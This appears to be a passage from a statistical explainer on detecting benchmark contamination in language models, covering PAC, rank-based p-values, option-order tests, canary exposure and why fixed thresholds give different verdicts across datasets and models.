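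The most likely explanation is a sign error in Equation 5. A proof in the paper's appendix treats the distance as zero or negative, which would be correct if the definition subtracted the higher average from the lower one. With that change, the decision rule gives 4.30 and 3.60 and ranks the two questions correctly.

Later results support this. *The Poisoned Chalice* (Koohestani, 2026), a bachelor's thesis that tests PAC on program code, prints the same formula but plots average scores of about +7. Swaps almost always increase the distance, so the printed formula should give negative averages, and the software behind the plot probably reverses the sign. An auditor who programs PAC from the printed equations should check the sign on a few texts that the model has certainly seen, because the wrong sign turns an AUC of 0.66 into 0.34.

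### How well PAC ranks texts

Ye and colleagues compared PAC with other scores on two collections of texts. WikiMIA contains 1,650 Wikipedia passages, and StackMIAsub, which they built, contains 8,267 posts from question-and-answer websites. They tested eight models on each, including LLaMA-13B and Pythia-6.9B. The table shows average AUCs.

| Score | WikiMIA | StackMIAsub |
|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 0.613 | 0.587 |
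| Average over the least probable 20% of tokens (Min-K%) | 0.629 | 0.593 |
| Difference score divided by the spread | 0.590 | 0.554 |
| PAC | 0.657 | 0.621 |

PAC had the highest average on both collections, but only by a modest margin, and results differed widely between models. On the same Wikipedia passages, PAC scored 0.706 with LLaMA-13B but only 0.560 with its successor, LLaMA2-13B.

The scaled difference score did worse than raw loss here, the opposite of what Mattern and colleagues found. This may be partly because Ye and colleagues made the copies by masking 30% of the tokens in each text and having another language model, T5, fill the gaps, whereas the original method replaced a single word. In the GPT-2 experiment, replacing two words instead of one halved the detection rate on news summaries, so 0.590 and 0.554 may understate how well the original method works. The models were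 also trained on these texts during pretraining, among vastly more data, which usually leaves a weaker trace than fine-tuning.

Ye and colleagues then changed one part of PAC at a time, using LLaMA-13B, to see which parts mattered. The full method had an AUC of 0.706 on WikiMIA and 0.648 on StackMIAsub. Using only the least probable tokens lowered these by 2.1% and 0.7%, while using only the most probable tokens lowered them by 14.4% and 22.0%. Nearly all the information is therefore in the least probable tokens, and including the most probable ones as well, the "polarized" part of the method, adds little.

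The copies helped only modestly. Scoring each text by its own distance, without copies, lowered performance by 4.2% on WikiMIA and 5.4% on StackMIAsub. Replacing the swaps with synonym replacements lowered it by 8.0% and 6.9%, and replacing them with random deletions lowered it by 7.2% and 6.3%. Of the three kinds of copy, only swaps did better than using no copies.

Swaps also worked badly with ordinary loss. When the researchers kept the swapped copies but replaced the distance with perplexity, the AUC fell by 17.4% and 22.3%. If these are relative changes, as in the paper's main comparison, the AUCs fell to about 0.58 and 0.50. LLaMA-13B's raw loss, without any copies, gave 0.664 and 0.605. A plausible explanation is that the damage from swaps varies so much from text to text that it hides the effect of training on the average loss. The success of swaps in PAC is therefore not a good reason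 to combine them with a plain difference score.

These comparisons may slightly overstate PAC's performance, because Ye and colleagues chose the percentages of tokens and the number of swaps by trying different settings on a reserved part of their question-and-answer data, also with LLaMA-13B.

### Old members and new non-members

A bigger problem is that WikiMIA and StackMIAsub both label their texts by date, since few developers publish their training data. WikiMIA takes its members from articles written before 2017 and its non-members from pages about events after the start of 2023. StackMIAsub uses posts from before 2017 as members and posts from May 2023 or later as non-members. A model that finished training in 2022 can't have seen the newer texts.

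But newer texts also differ in subject and style. An article about a 2023 election contains candidates and events that are absent from the model's training data, and their names are likely to be among the article's least probable tokens. The names in an article about a 2012 election appear in thousands of other documents, so the model would probably predict that article better even if it had been left out of the training data. An AUC above 0.5 may therefore partly reflect how familiar the subject is.

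Comparing a text with its own copies helps somewhat, because an unfamiliar name appears in both, but it doesn't solve the problem. Separating the two halves of a famous name makes the second half much harder to predict, while the second half of an unknown name was already hard to predict. Swaps can therefore raise the loss more on old texts than on new ones, which increases the members' scores for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

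One result from Ye and colleagues fits this concern. They had GPT-3.5 lightly reword every text and repeated the comparison. PAC's average AUC on WikiMIA barely changed, from 0.657 to 0.659, and raw loss's rose from 0.613 to 0.619. They present this as evidence that PAC is robust to rewording, but it would also be expected if the scores depended largely on subject matter, which rewording preserves. The evidence is not decisive, because the rewording kept most of the original phrases, and PAC's AUC on StackMIAsub fell from 0.621 to 0.577.

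A threshold that separates old encyclopedia articles from new ones might classify an entire benchmark by how familiar its subjects are, so it is risky for a benchmark auditor to reuse one.

### PAC on program code

Many benchmarks consist of programming tasks, and moving a single token can do more harm in code than in prose. Koohestani, Al-Kaswan and colleagues (2026), in *AST-PAC*, tested PAC on Java files with four models. Three specialise in code, and the fourth, SmolLM3, is a general language model. The table lists the AUCs for separating exact members from non-members.

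| Model | Raw loss | PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Mellum-4B | 0.629 | 0.712 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 0.634 | 0.678 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.622 | 0.662 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.572 | 0.579 |

PAC beat raw loss on all three code models but made almost no difference on SmolLM3. Mislabelled files may partly explain the weak result for SmolLM3. The model's training data is broad, and the researchers note that it may include some of the files they counted as non-members.

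For Mellum, the best case by AUC, Koohestani reports results at the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. At that threshold, PAC flagged 51% of the exact members and, judging by the reported precision, about 19% of the non-members. Choosing the threshold required knowing which items were members, so an auditor who doesn't know this would probably do worse.

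The scores also flagged files that only resembled training files. For StarCoder2-3B, PAC's AUC was 0.661 for near-duplicates of members and 0.662 for exact members. Koohestani and colleagues take this to mean that light editing does not hide the use of someone's code. They also acknowledge that two files may be similar only because both contain standard licence text or other common passages. In that case, the model may never have trained on the near-duplicate or anything distinctive in it.

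How much PAC improved on raw loss depended on the kind of file. On StarCoder2-3B, Koohestani found almost no gain in AUC for the smallest files (0.615 for PAC against 0.614 for raw loss) and a small one for the next size up (0.710 against 0.689). For the largest files, the AUC of raw loss fell to 0.520, almost chance, while PAC's fell to 0.625. PAC did best on files made up mostly of letters and digits, which tend to have long names and many comments. Its AUC was 0.718 on these files and 0.642 on files with somewhat more punctuation.

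Code follows strict rules, so swaps often make it invalid. Consider these two Java statements:

`int width = 5; int height = 9;`

Swapping "5" and "height" produces:

`int width = height; int 5 = 9;`

The second statement is now invalid, since a number can't be a variable name. Any competent code model will give it a high loss, whether or not it has seen the original. In a long file, dozens of such errors add up, and the copies' losses become a poor estimate of what the original's loss would be if the model hadn't seen it.

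Koohestani and colleagues therefore tried copies that remain syntactically valid. Their variant, AST-PAC, parses the file into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the program fit together. It then swaps only parts of the same kind, such as two numbers or two declarations. In the example, it might swap the 5 and the 9, which changes what the program does but leaves it grammatical.

The valid copies did not improve detection. AST-PAC performed better as files became more complex, while ordinary PAC tended to get worse. But in Koohestani's detailed results for Mellum and StarCoder2-3B, ordinary PAC had the higher AUC in every category of file size, complexity and share of letters and digits. Their AUCs were closest on complex files, at 0.639 for AST-PAC and 0.643 for PAC on StarCoder2-3B. On small files, AST-PAC's AUC was only 0.574, well below that of raw loss.

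AST-PAC also changed much less of each file than random swaps did, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of using valid copies. Random swaps altered about 35% of a typical file, whatever its complexity. AST-PAC altered about 5% of simple files and 17% of complex ones, and it left comments and most names unchanged. A copy that keeps 95% of a memorised file probably keeps most of the memorised wording, so its loss is nearly as low as the original's and the difference is small. A fairer test would adjust both methods until they changed the same share of each file.

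The choice of copies also changed the scale of the scores. For the same models and collection of files, Koohestani's average scores were around 7 with random swaps and roughly 1 to 2 with valid copies. A threshold of 4 would flag most of the files with random swaps but few with valid copies.

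## Scoring an item by its rank among the augmented versions

A threshold on the difference score depends on the scale of the losses, which changes with the model, the text and the way of making copies. An auditor can avoid this by counting how many copies have a loss at or below the original's and ignoring how far apart the losses are. With K augmented versions,

rank score = (1 + number of copies with a loss at or below the original's) / (K + 1)

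and a lower score is more suspicious. The exam question from the previous section had a loss of 2.10, and its copies had losses of 2.31, 2.24, 2.42, 2.05 and 2.28. Only one copy, at 2.05, is at or below 2.10, so the rank score is 2/6, or 0.33.

### Why the score is a p-value

The rank score is a valid p-value if the original and its copies are exchangeable for a model that has trained on none of them. This means that swapping the original with any of the copies would leave the joint probability of their losses unchanged. The proof is short:

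1. Sort the K+1 losses from lowest to highest. If the texts are exchangeable and no losses tie, the original is equally likely to be in any of the K+1 positions.
2. An original in position j has a rank score of j/(K+1).
3. The probability of a score of j/(K+1) or less is therefore the probability that the original is in one of the first j positions, which is j/(K+1).

Ties can only raise the score, because a tied copy is ranked ahead of the original. An auditor who flags every score of 0.05 or less will therefore flag at most 5% of unseen items, regardless of the model. The exam question's score of 0.33 is no evidence of contamination, since a third of unseen questions would score that low.

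The number of augmented copies limits how low the score can go. With five copies, the score is never below 1/6, or about 0.17, so a threshold of 0.05 would clear every item, however well the model had memorised it. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 copies, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99. An auditor who tests 1,000 items and wants at most a 5% chance of any false flags would normally divide 0.05 by 1,000. Reaching the resulting threshold of 0.00005 takes at least 19,999 copies of each item.

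### What ranking loses and gains

Ranking discards the size of the gap between the original's loss and those of its copies. If the exam question had a loss of 2.04, just below the lowest loss among its copies, it would score 1/6. It would also score 1/6 with a loss of 0.50, although a gap that large would be a strong sign of memorisation.

Doubling every loss, or replacing losses with perplexities, doesn't change the rank score, because the order stays the same. Outliers also affect it less. In the previous section, raising one clumsy copy's loss from 2.42 to 3.42 more than doubled the difference score, but the rank score stays at 2/6.

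Ranking does not remove the bias b, and it can make the bias harder to correct. In the earlier example with b = 1.2, the difference score was 1.5 for a memorised item and 1.2 for an unseen one, so a threshold between those scores could still separate the items. But with a bias that large, nearly every original has a lower loss than all its copies, so nearly every item, memorised or unseen, gets the lowest possible rank score.

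Word replacement also violates exchangeability. Each copy differs from the original by one word, but two copies usually differ by two. The original is therefore the version most similar to the others, so someone could pick it out without running a model. Reordering the options avoids this, because shuffling any one of the 24 orders produces the same set of 24.

The rank score compares an item with its own augmented copies, while the AUC measures how well a detector ranks different items against each other. If a model retained nothing from its training data, rank scores among exchangeable copies would be valid p-values, but their AUC would be 0.5. *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) describes a different score, also called Rank, which averages each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens and uses no copies.

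### The option-order test

Ni and colleagues published a rank test for multiple-choice items in 2025. It computes the log-probability of the question with its options in each possible order, and flags the item if the published order is the most probable. The question comes first and never changes, so only the options affect the ranking.

An item with four options has 24 possible orders, the original and 23 copies, so a flag corresponds to a rank score of 1/24, or 0.042. The number of options determines how strict the test is. Five options give 120 orders and a score of 1/120. Three options give six orders, so the lowest possible score is 1/6 and the item can't reach 0.05.

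The test looks only for memorisation of the published order. If a developer shuffled the options before training, the model may have memorised a different order. Ni and colleagues therefore have a second algorithm, which looks for any order that is unusually probable. It uses an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly cuts the range of values at random points. A value far from the others is soon alone in its interval and gets a low score. The algorithm flags the item if the score of the most probable order is below a threshold, which they set at −0.20 for items with four options and −0.25 for items with five. (The text of the paper sometimes drops the minus sign. An auditor who used +0.20 would probably flag almost everything.)

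One item in their study asks which of four meteor showers moonlight would disturb most in 2022. For Qwen2-7B, the published order of the answer options was not the most probable, so the first algorithm did not flag the item. The second algorithm flagged the item because another order was the most probable by a wide enough margin.

The second algorithm's score isn't a p-value. Some order always has the highest probability, even in an item the model hasn't seen, and exchangeability doesn't determine how often that order will stand out by a given amount. So the auditor again has to choose a threshold, and needs unseen items to measure how many false positives that threshold produces.

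### What the leaderboard showed

Ni and colleagues ran both algorithms on 35 open models, all now at least two years old. They used MMLU, two similar Chinese benchmarks called CMMLU and C-Eval, and a Chinese medical benchmark called CMB.

On CMB, the first algorithm flagged 42% of items for Qwen2-72B. Each item has five options, which can be ordered 120 ways, so the chance rate is about 0.8%. Flag rates for the Qwen family were almost ten times those for other models. This comparison is stronger evidence of contamination than the 42% alone, because a more natural published order should tend to raise the flag rates of other models too. The effect might be greater for larger models, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

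On CMMLU, the first algorithm flagged only about 4% of items for most models, close to the chance rate of 1/24. The second algorithm flagged many more, especially for the Qwen family. Ni and colleagues suggest that either the benchmark's creators or the models' developers shuffled the options. Alternatively, a threshold of −0.20 may flag many items the models haven't seen. The 4% result doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because the first algorithm would give the same result whether the models had never seen CMMLU or had trained on it with shuffled options.

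Flag rates differed much less between models on MMLU, though Qwen2-72B again had the highest. Within the Qwen family, larger models tended to have higher flag rates. Ni and colleagues suggest that larger models train on more data and remember it better. GLM4-9B and MiniCPM3-4B had the lowest rates on MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval.

### From single flags to a count

A flag on one item is weak evidence, because one in 24 unseen four-option items is flagged by chance. The number of flags across a benchmark can be much stronger evidence. Among 1,000 unseen four-option items, the published order should rank first in about 42. If the items are independent, the standard deviation of that count is √(1,000 × 1/24 × 23/24), or 6.3. A count of 60 would be 2.9 standard deviations above the expected value, and a count at least that high would occur by chance well under 1% of the time.

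Suppose a model has memorised 50 of the 1,000 items so well that their published order always ranks first. About 40 of the other 950 will also rank first by chance, for a total of about 90. This is more than seven standard deviations above the 42 expected by chance alone, but the auditor can't tell which of the 90 the model has memorised. If the model has memorised only ten items, the expected total is about 51, which is within ordinary variation.

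Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) point out in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* that two scores with similar AUCs can differ in their power to detect contamination in a small share of items, so the AUC doesn't show how well such a count works.

The calculation also depends on the items being independent. Many MMLU questions about moral scenarios share the same four options in the same order, so a model that has a lower loss on this order will have it in all of them. If the 1,000 items came in groups of ten that always ranked alike, the standard deviation would be 20, and a count of 60 would be unremarkable. Shihab and colleagues recommend treating clusters of related items, not single items, as the independent units.

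### When the published order is more natural

A larger problem is that the chance rate of 1/24 applies only if the published order is no more natural than the others, and numbers sorted by size are more natural. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 items have options in ascending order, such as 12, 15, 18 and 21, and the model always assigns that order the highest probability. All 100 will rank first even if none were in the training data. About 38 of the other 900 will rank first by chance, for a total of about 138, which is about 15 standard deviations above the expected 42.

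"All of the above" has a smaller effect. If a model's loss is much lower when that option comes last, the published order is effectively ranked against only the five other orders that also put it last, so its chance of ranking first rises from 1/24 to 1/6. An auditor can correct for this by leaving that option in place and shuffling only the other three, but then the lowest possible rank score is also 1/6. It's probably best to exclude items whose options have an obvious order.

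*Simulating Training Data Leakage in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for LLM Evaluation*, by Hidayat, Al Kautsar and colleagues, shows how much the assumption can matter. For each of four models, they chose 600 MMLU items that the model had answered incorrectly and predicted less well than average, to reduce the chance that it had already been trained on them. They trained the model on 300 of these for ten passes and kept the other 300 out of training as non-members. They did the same with HellaSwag, a benchmark in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage.

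The table gives the lowest and highest flag rates across the four models. The rates for non-members follow from the paper's precision and recall.

| Test | Chance rate | HellaSwag non-members | MMLU non-members | HellaSwag members | MMLU members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 orders | 4.2% | 5% | 24–36% | 67–97% | 87–99% |
| Permutation-R | 8.3% | 7–9% | 26–39% | 67–97% | 88–99% |
| Permutation-Q | 8.3% | 7–12% | 30–40% | 85–100% | 99–100% |

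On HellaSwag, the full test flagged almost exactly as many non-members as the theory predicts. The wording of its continuations gives little reason to prefer one order over another. On MMLU, the test flagged six to nine times as many as predicted. (In Ni and colleagues' own validation, too, the false-positive rate was well above 1/24 for MMLU on LLaMA2.)

Natural option orders are one possible explanation. The models may also have trained on these MMLU items before the experiment, since a wrong answer doesn't prove that an item is new. Or the extra training may have taught them option lists that appear in both halves, such as those in the moral scenarios. Running the test before the extra training would show how much these shared lists contributed. A model older than MMLU, such as GPT-2, could help separate the other two explanations, because any preference it has for the published orders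 can't come from training on the benchmark.

Whatever the cause, 1/24 is too low to use as the false-positive rate for MMLU. At the rates in the table, 1,000 items left out of the extra training would produce 240 to 360 flags, not the 42 expected from 1/24. In *AnesSuite*, the published order ranked first in about 10% of items, so the excess over 1/24 probably varies a good deal between benchmarks.

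### Cheaper versions of the test

The other two tests in the table need fewer computations. Permutation-R leaves out orders that tend to get similar log-probabilities. Hidayat and colleagues measured the average absolute difference in log-probability between every pair of orders on three models, then removed one order from each of the most similar pairs, which left 12 of the 24. This halves the number of computations but doubles the chance rate to 1/12.

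Permutation-Q shows the model only two options at a time. An item with four options has 12 ordered pairs, and the test flags the item if the first two options, in their published order, have the highest log-probability. Using pairs instead of full orders leaves fewer versions to score, and the difference grows with the number of options. An item with ten options has 3,628,800 full orders but only 90 ordered pairs.

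Permutation-Q detected more members than the full test, but part of the gain on HellaSwag may come from its higher chance rate. The pairs also contain different text, so a pair of short or common options can rank first because it is easier to predict. Memorisation outweighed this effect in most items after ten passes of training, but it might not after a single exposure.

DE-COP, which *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* uses for comparison, ranks a passage against its paraphrases without using log-probabilities, so it works on closed models. The model has to pick the real passage from a list that also includes three machine paraphrases. A model may be able to recognise human writing without having seen the passage in training, so a success rate above the 25% expected from guessing doesn't prove exposure.

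### Exposure

The idea of ranking a text among alternatives predates its use on benchmarks. Carlini, Liu and colleagues developed it in *The Secret Sharer* (2018) to measure whether models memorise private data. They inserted a random sentence, called a canary, into a small collection of financial news, trained a model on it, and ranked the canary among all the sentences they could have inserted instead. They defined

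exposure = log₂(number of possible canaries) − log₂(rank of the inserted canary)

Exposure is the negative base-2 logarithm of the rank score, which is the rank divided by the number of possibilities. A rank score of 2/6 corresponds to an exposure of 1.58.

In one experiment the canary was "The random number is 281265017". The inserted number was the most probable of the billion possible nine-digit endings, so it had the maximum exposure of 29.9. It was about 15 times as probable as the runner-up, 281265117, which differs by one digit. The other leading candidates were also close variants of the canary, which fits the earlier point that memorising a text also lowers the loss on its near-copies.

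A high rank doesn't mean the model will generate the text. After "The random number is", the most likely next digit was 0, although the canary's number began with 2. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) still uses exposure to study memorisation in fine-tuning. It therefore measures separately whether the model can generate the secret.

Calculating a billion losses takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues also estimated exposure by fitting a smooth curve to the losses of a sample of alternatives. The curve gives an estimate of how rare a loss as low as the canary's would be, even if no sampled alternative has a loss that low. A benchmark auditor could use the same method to get below the limit of 1/(K+1) and to use the gap size, which ranking discards. The estimate would depend on how well the curve fits at its extreme end, where there are few or no data points.

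Jagielski (2023), in *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure*, calculates that exposure without memorisation has a median of 1 and a mean of about 1.44, so an average above 1 is not in itself a sign of memorisation. Jagielski also relates exposure to a detector's error rates. If the threshold is the median canary's loss, the detector flags half the canaries. If 1% of the unused alternatives have losses below that threshold, the false-positive rate is 1% and the median exposure is 6.6.

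This works because all the canaries share one set of alternatives and the detector applies one loss threshold to all of them. Each benchmark item has its own augmented versions, so the relationship doesn't carry over directly.

### Ranking whole test sets

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to the order of the items in a benchmark file, which a model trained on the file may have memorised. The test joins the items in their published order, computes the log-probability of the whole sequence, and ranks it among those of random shuffles. The score has the same form as the item-level rank score, with shuffled files in place of the augmented versions.

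It also has the same lower limit, so with 25 shuffles the p-value can't fall below 0.038. A second version avoids this limit by splitting the file into shards, shuffling the items within each one, and measuring how much more probable the published order is than the average shuffle. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across shards is above zero. This version uses the size of the differences, so its p-values can be far smaller, but they are only approximate for a finite number of shards.

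To validate both versions, they trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten test sets repeated between one and 100 times. They first shuffled each test set to make its items exchangeable. These are some of the results:

| Test set | Copies in the training data | Rank test, p-value | Sharded test, p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1 | 0.099 | 0.156 |
| HellaSwag | 1 | 0.485 | 0.478 |
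| MNLI | 10 | 0.009 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| TruthfulQA | 10 | 0.009 | 3 × 10⁻¹³ |

The two values of 0.009 are the lowest possible with 100 shuffles. Neither version detected any test set that appeared only once, and in another experiment the sharded test became reasonably reliable at around four copies. A developer who shuffled the items before training would also remove most of the signal, so passing the test is weak evidence that a benchmark is clean. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) used the sharded test, among others, to select pairs of models and benchmarks to treat as uncontaminated, but some of those models could have been trained on one or two copies of the benchmark.

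Oren and colleagues then tested existing models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on the science questions of ARC-Easy. They call this borderline because they ran dozens of tests, and some low values will occur by chance.

MMLU consists of 57 files, and the test flagged 14 of them for GPT-2, which is older than MMLU, or for BioMedLM, which trained only on biomedical papers, so these flags were probably false positives. Oren and colleagues suspect that the items in these files are not exchangeable, for instance because related questions appear together. They excluded the 14 files and combined the results from the rest, which gave p-values of 0.014 for LLaMA2-7B and 0.011 for Mistral-7B. They treat these values as only suggestive, because the filter was a rule of thumb and the combined results were not independent.

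### Randomly chosen alternatives

The problems with MMLU illustrate a general argument that Zhang, Das and colleagues make in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024). To convince a court, they argue, an accuser has to show that the model would be unlikely to behave as it does if it had not trained on the text. Measuring this directly would require retraining the model many times without the text, which outsiders cannot do and most developers cannot afford.

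Testing a model on other texts it hasn't seen can't fully establish the false-positive rate for a particular text. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model that never trained on a text has a low loss on it half the time, because of randomness in training, but always has a high loss on other unseen texts. The false-positive rate measured on those other texts would be zero, although the true rate for this text is 50%.

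A publisher can solve this problem by drawing the text at random from a set of N alternatives. If the model's training doesn't depend on the draw, the chance that the drawn text is among the model's k most probable alternatives is at most k/N, even if the model assigns the alternatives very different probabilities. A test that flags only texts in the top k therefore has a false-positive rate of at most k/N, and establishing this bound requires no retraining.

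Most augmented versions of benchmark items don't meet this condition. An auditor makes 100 rewordings of an MMLU question from its published text, so the question's author didn't choose the original wording at random from a list that included them. Earlier unpublished drafts would not be much better, because the published version is usually more polished.

Even if the original version was chosen at random, the test can fail when its publication affects other training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random and could equally well have picked Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still assign a higher probability to the text with "Harry Potter", because many other pages mention the name. This matters less to a benchmark auditor than to a court in a copyright case, because a model that learned the published order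 of a question's options from a study website has still seen the question.

For an existing benchmark, a rank score of 0.05 means a 5% false-positive rate only if there is good reason to think the published version was no more natural than its alternatives. Shihab and colleagues check a similar assumption by training a classifier on the texts alone, which should be unable to distinguish the groups that the audit compares. An auditor could apply the same check to published and reordered options. If the classifier can tell them apart from the text alone, the rank score may be measuring the same textual pattern.

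Creators of new benchmarks can make the assumption true. Before release, they can randomly shuffle each question's options and the order of the items, and publish that they did so, as Oren and colleagues recommend for item order. They can also add a random string to the file, a method Zhang and colleagues consider sound. If the string is chosen from a billion equally likely possibilities, a model that never trained on it has at most a 1% chance of ranking it among the ten million most probable.

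## Why one threshold gives different verdicts on different datasets and models

A fixed threshold on the difference score would treat all benchmarks alike only if unseen items had similar scores in every dataset and model. They don't, because memorisation is only one of three parts of the score:

difference score = offset + memorisation effect + noise

The offset, called b in earlier sections, is the average score of items the model has not seen, and it measures the effect of the alteration alone. The memorisation effect is the average amount that exposure adds to the score. The noise is how far an item's score departs from the average, because rewording affects some questions more than others and because the auditor makes a limited number of copies. Below, "spread" means the standard deviation of this noise across items, not the standard deviation across one item's copies, which the scaled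 score uses.

Every combination of dataset, model and alteration has its own offset and spread, and the auditor sees only the total.

### Two clean benchmarks, two verdicts

Suppose a model has seen neither benchmark A nor benchmark B. An auditor flags every item with a score above 0.20 and calls a benchmark contaminated if more than 10% of its items are flagged. The noise follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.10. On benchmark A the offset is 0.05, so the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the average unseen item. The auditor flags 6.7% of the items and clears the benchmark. On benchmark B the offset is 0.15, so the threshold is only half a standard deviation above the average. The auditor flags 30.9% of the items and wrongly calls B contaminated.

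If the model had memorised every item in A and this raised each score by 0.10, A's flag rate would also be 30.9%. The flag rate alone can't distinguish a fully memorised A from a clean B. The table shows two more cases.

| Benchmark | Offset | Spread | Flag rate if unseen | Flag rate if fully memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.10 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| B | 0.15 | 0.10 | 30.9% | 69.1% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22.7% | 40.1% |
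| D | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.6% | 6.7% |

C has the same offset as A but noisier scores, and the auditor judges it contaminated even when it is clean. D could arise if the copies are machine paraphrases, which are often easier to predict than the originals. The auditor would judge D clean even if the model had memorised all of it.

The AUC doesn't show any of this, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change their order. In A, B and D, a memorised item outscores an unseen one 76% of the time.

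Even an AUC computed over several datasets at once can hide the problem. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on nine kinds of text from the public training data of the OLMo 2 models. When they pooled all nine and computed a single AUC, detectors that need no labelled examples lost only 0.02 on average. A drop that small doesn't show that one threshold would work for every kind of text. Pooling A and B would lower the AUC only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.74, yet a threshold of 0.20 would flag more than four times as many unseen items in B as in A.

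The verdict of a majority rule also depends on the threshold. *Self-Comparison for Dataset-Level Membership Inference in Large (Vision-)Language Models* (2024) examines a rule that counts a dataset as a member if more than half of its items have a loss below the threshold. The rule clears every dataset if the threshold is below the median loss of both members and non-members, and flags every dataset if it is above both medians. It gives the right answers only when the threshold is between the two medians. For the difference score, that range is 0.05 to 0.15 on benchmark A and 0.15 to 0.25 on benchmark B, so no single threshold works for both.

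### What moves the offset and the spread

Item length matters because the score is the change in total loss divided by the number of tokens. Replacing one word therefore gives a smaller offset and a smaller spread in long questions than in short ones. If the number of changes grows with length, as with PAC's swaps, the offset stays about the same, but the spread still shrinks because each score averages over more changes.

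A smaller spread lowers the false-positive rate when the offset is below the threshold, but raises it when the offset is above. With a threshold of 0.20 and an offset of 0.15, halving the spread from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the rate from 30.9% to 15.9%. With an offset of 0.25, the same change raises the rate from 69% to 84%.

The score is the drop in a question's total log-probability divided by its number of tokens, which depends on the tokenizer. Suppose altering a question lowers its log-probability by 8 under each of two models. If one model's tokenizer splits the question into 32 tokens and the other's splits it into 50, the scores are 0.25 and 0.16, and a threshold of 0.20 flags the question only for the first model.

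Translating a benchmark can change the verdict. A tokenizer built mainly for English tends to split other languages into more pieces, which lowers the score. But the model that suggests replacement words may be worse in the other language, and clumsier copies raise the score. Format also affects the score, as with the stock phrases of exam questions and the strict syntax of program code.

Chen, Han and Miyao (2024), in *A Statistical and Multi-Perspective Revisiting of the Membership Inference Attack*, found that the best threshold varied between kinds of text, between samples of the same kind, and between model sizes. They used six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, and texts from the Pile, the public collection on which those models trained. They ran each detection method 4,860 times, varying the kind of text, its length and the model size, and looked for the threshold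 that best balanced the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate.

They attribute the differences between kinds of text to log-probabilities, which are generally higher where a model predicts the next token with more certainty. The method that depended least on model size compares generated text with the real continuation, using a separate model to measure similarity.

Some of the variation is probably chance. Most of the AUCs were between 0.50 and 0.52, and when members and non-members have nearly the same scores, the "best" threshold depends largely on which texts are in the sample. Most of the methods tested use only the text's own probabilities, though PAC, which compares the text with altered copies, was also included. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a borrowed threshold is unreliable than of how large the error would be for a difference score.

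The memorisation effect also varies, so an auditor who knew the offset exactly could still get different verdicts after the same exposure. Shi and colleagues used GSM8K problems and web pages from the OLMo 2 models' training data as members. The problems typically occurred six times each in that data, and the web pages nine times. Yet the eight better detectors had an average AUC of 0.88 on the problems and only 0.62 on the web pages.

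The effect of model size also varied, depending on which stage of training the text came from. For text from the middle stage, which includes GSM8K, the AUC of Shi and colleagues' version of the neighbourhood attack rose from 0.59 on the 1B model to 0.76 on the 32B model. For text from the first stage, it was 0.54 or 0.55 at all four model sizes.

### Post-training

Most models that people use have gone through post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Post-Training Feature Shifts for LLM Data Contamination Detection*, tested the same detector on the same book excerpts with Qwen2.5-7B and its post-trained version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The AUC fell from 0.936 for the original model to 0.888 for the post-trained one. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the true-positive rate fell from 68.2%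 to 53.6%.

They attribute this to the style of the assistant's replies, which raises the scores of non-members and pushes some of them over the threshold. Each of the two true-positive rates is based on a threshold set to give 5% false positives on that model, so the rates understate the problem for an auditor who reuses a threshold. If the auditor keeps the base model's threshold and the non-members' scores rise, the false-positive rate also rises.

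The VeilProbe detector examines the text a model generates, not the model's loss on a given text, so its numbers don't carry over to the difference score. But post-training also changes the probabilities used to compute the loss, so it very likely shifts the offset. Song, Lai and colleagues (2024) note in *Both Text and Images Leaked!* that the differences in token probabilities that loss-based tests depend on are less pronounced in instruction-tuned models that process both images and text.

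The wording around an item can change its score even when the model stays the same. Yang and colleagues put cues such as "Answer" or "Summary" in front of texts known to be absent from the training data, and some of these cues raised the detector's scores. They caution that such shifts may come from the dataset or the detector itself, not only from post-training. A loss-based test involves a similar choice between scoring the question alone and scoring it inside the chat format the developer used to train the assistant. A threshold chosen for one format may not suit the other.

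### The same rule on LLaMA2 and Qwen2

The option-order test has no adjustable threshold, because it flags an item when the published order of the options is the most probable of all the orders. Its error rate still varied in validation runs by Ni and colleagues. They trained LLaMA2-7B on 500 of 1,000 selected MMLU questions and applied the test to all 1,000. They did the same with Qwen2-7B and CMMLU, the Chinese counterpart of MMLU.

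They report precision, which is the share of flagged items that were members, and recall, which is another name for the true-positive rate. Because the two halves were the same size, the false-positive rate follows from these:

false-positive rate = recall × (1/precision − 1)

For LLaMA2 after one pass through the 500 questions, this is 0.620 × (1/0.760 − 1), or 19.6%. For Qwen2, it is 0.262 × (1/0.824 − 1), or 5.6%. For a model with no preference for the published order, it would be 4.2% in both cases.

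The next table also includes their second algorithm, which flags an item if its most probable order is a large enough outlier. All figures are flag rates after one pass of training.

| Rule | LLaMA2 on MMLU, left out | LLaMA2 on MMLU, trained on | Qwen2 on CMMLU, left out | Qwen2 on CMMLU, trained on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published order is the most probable | 20% | 62% | 6% | 26% |
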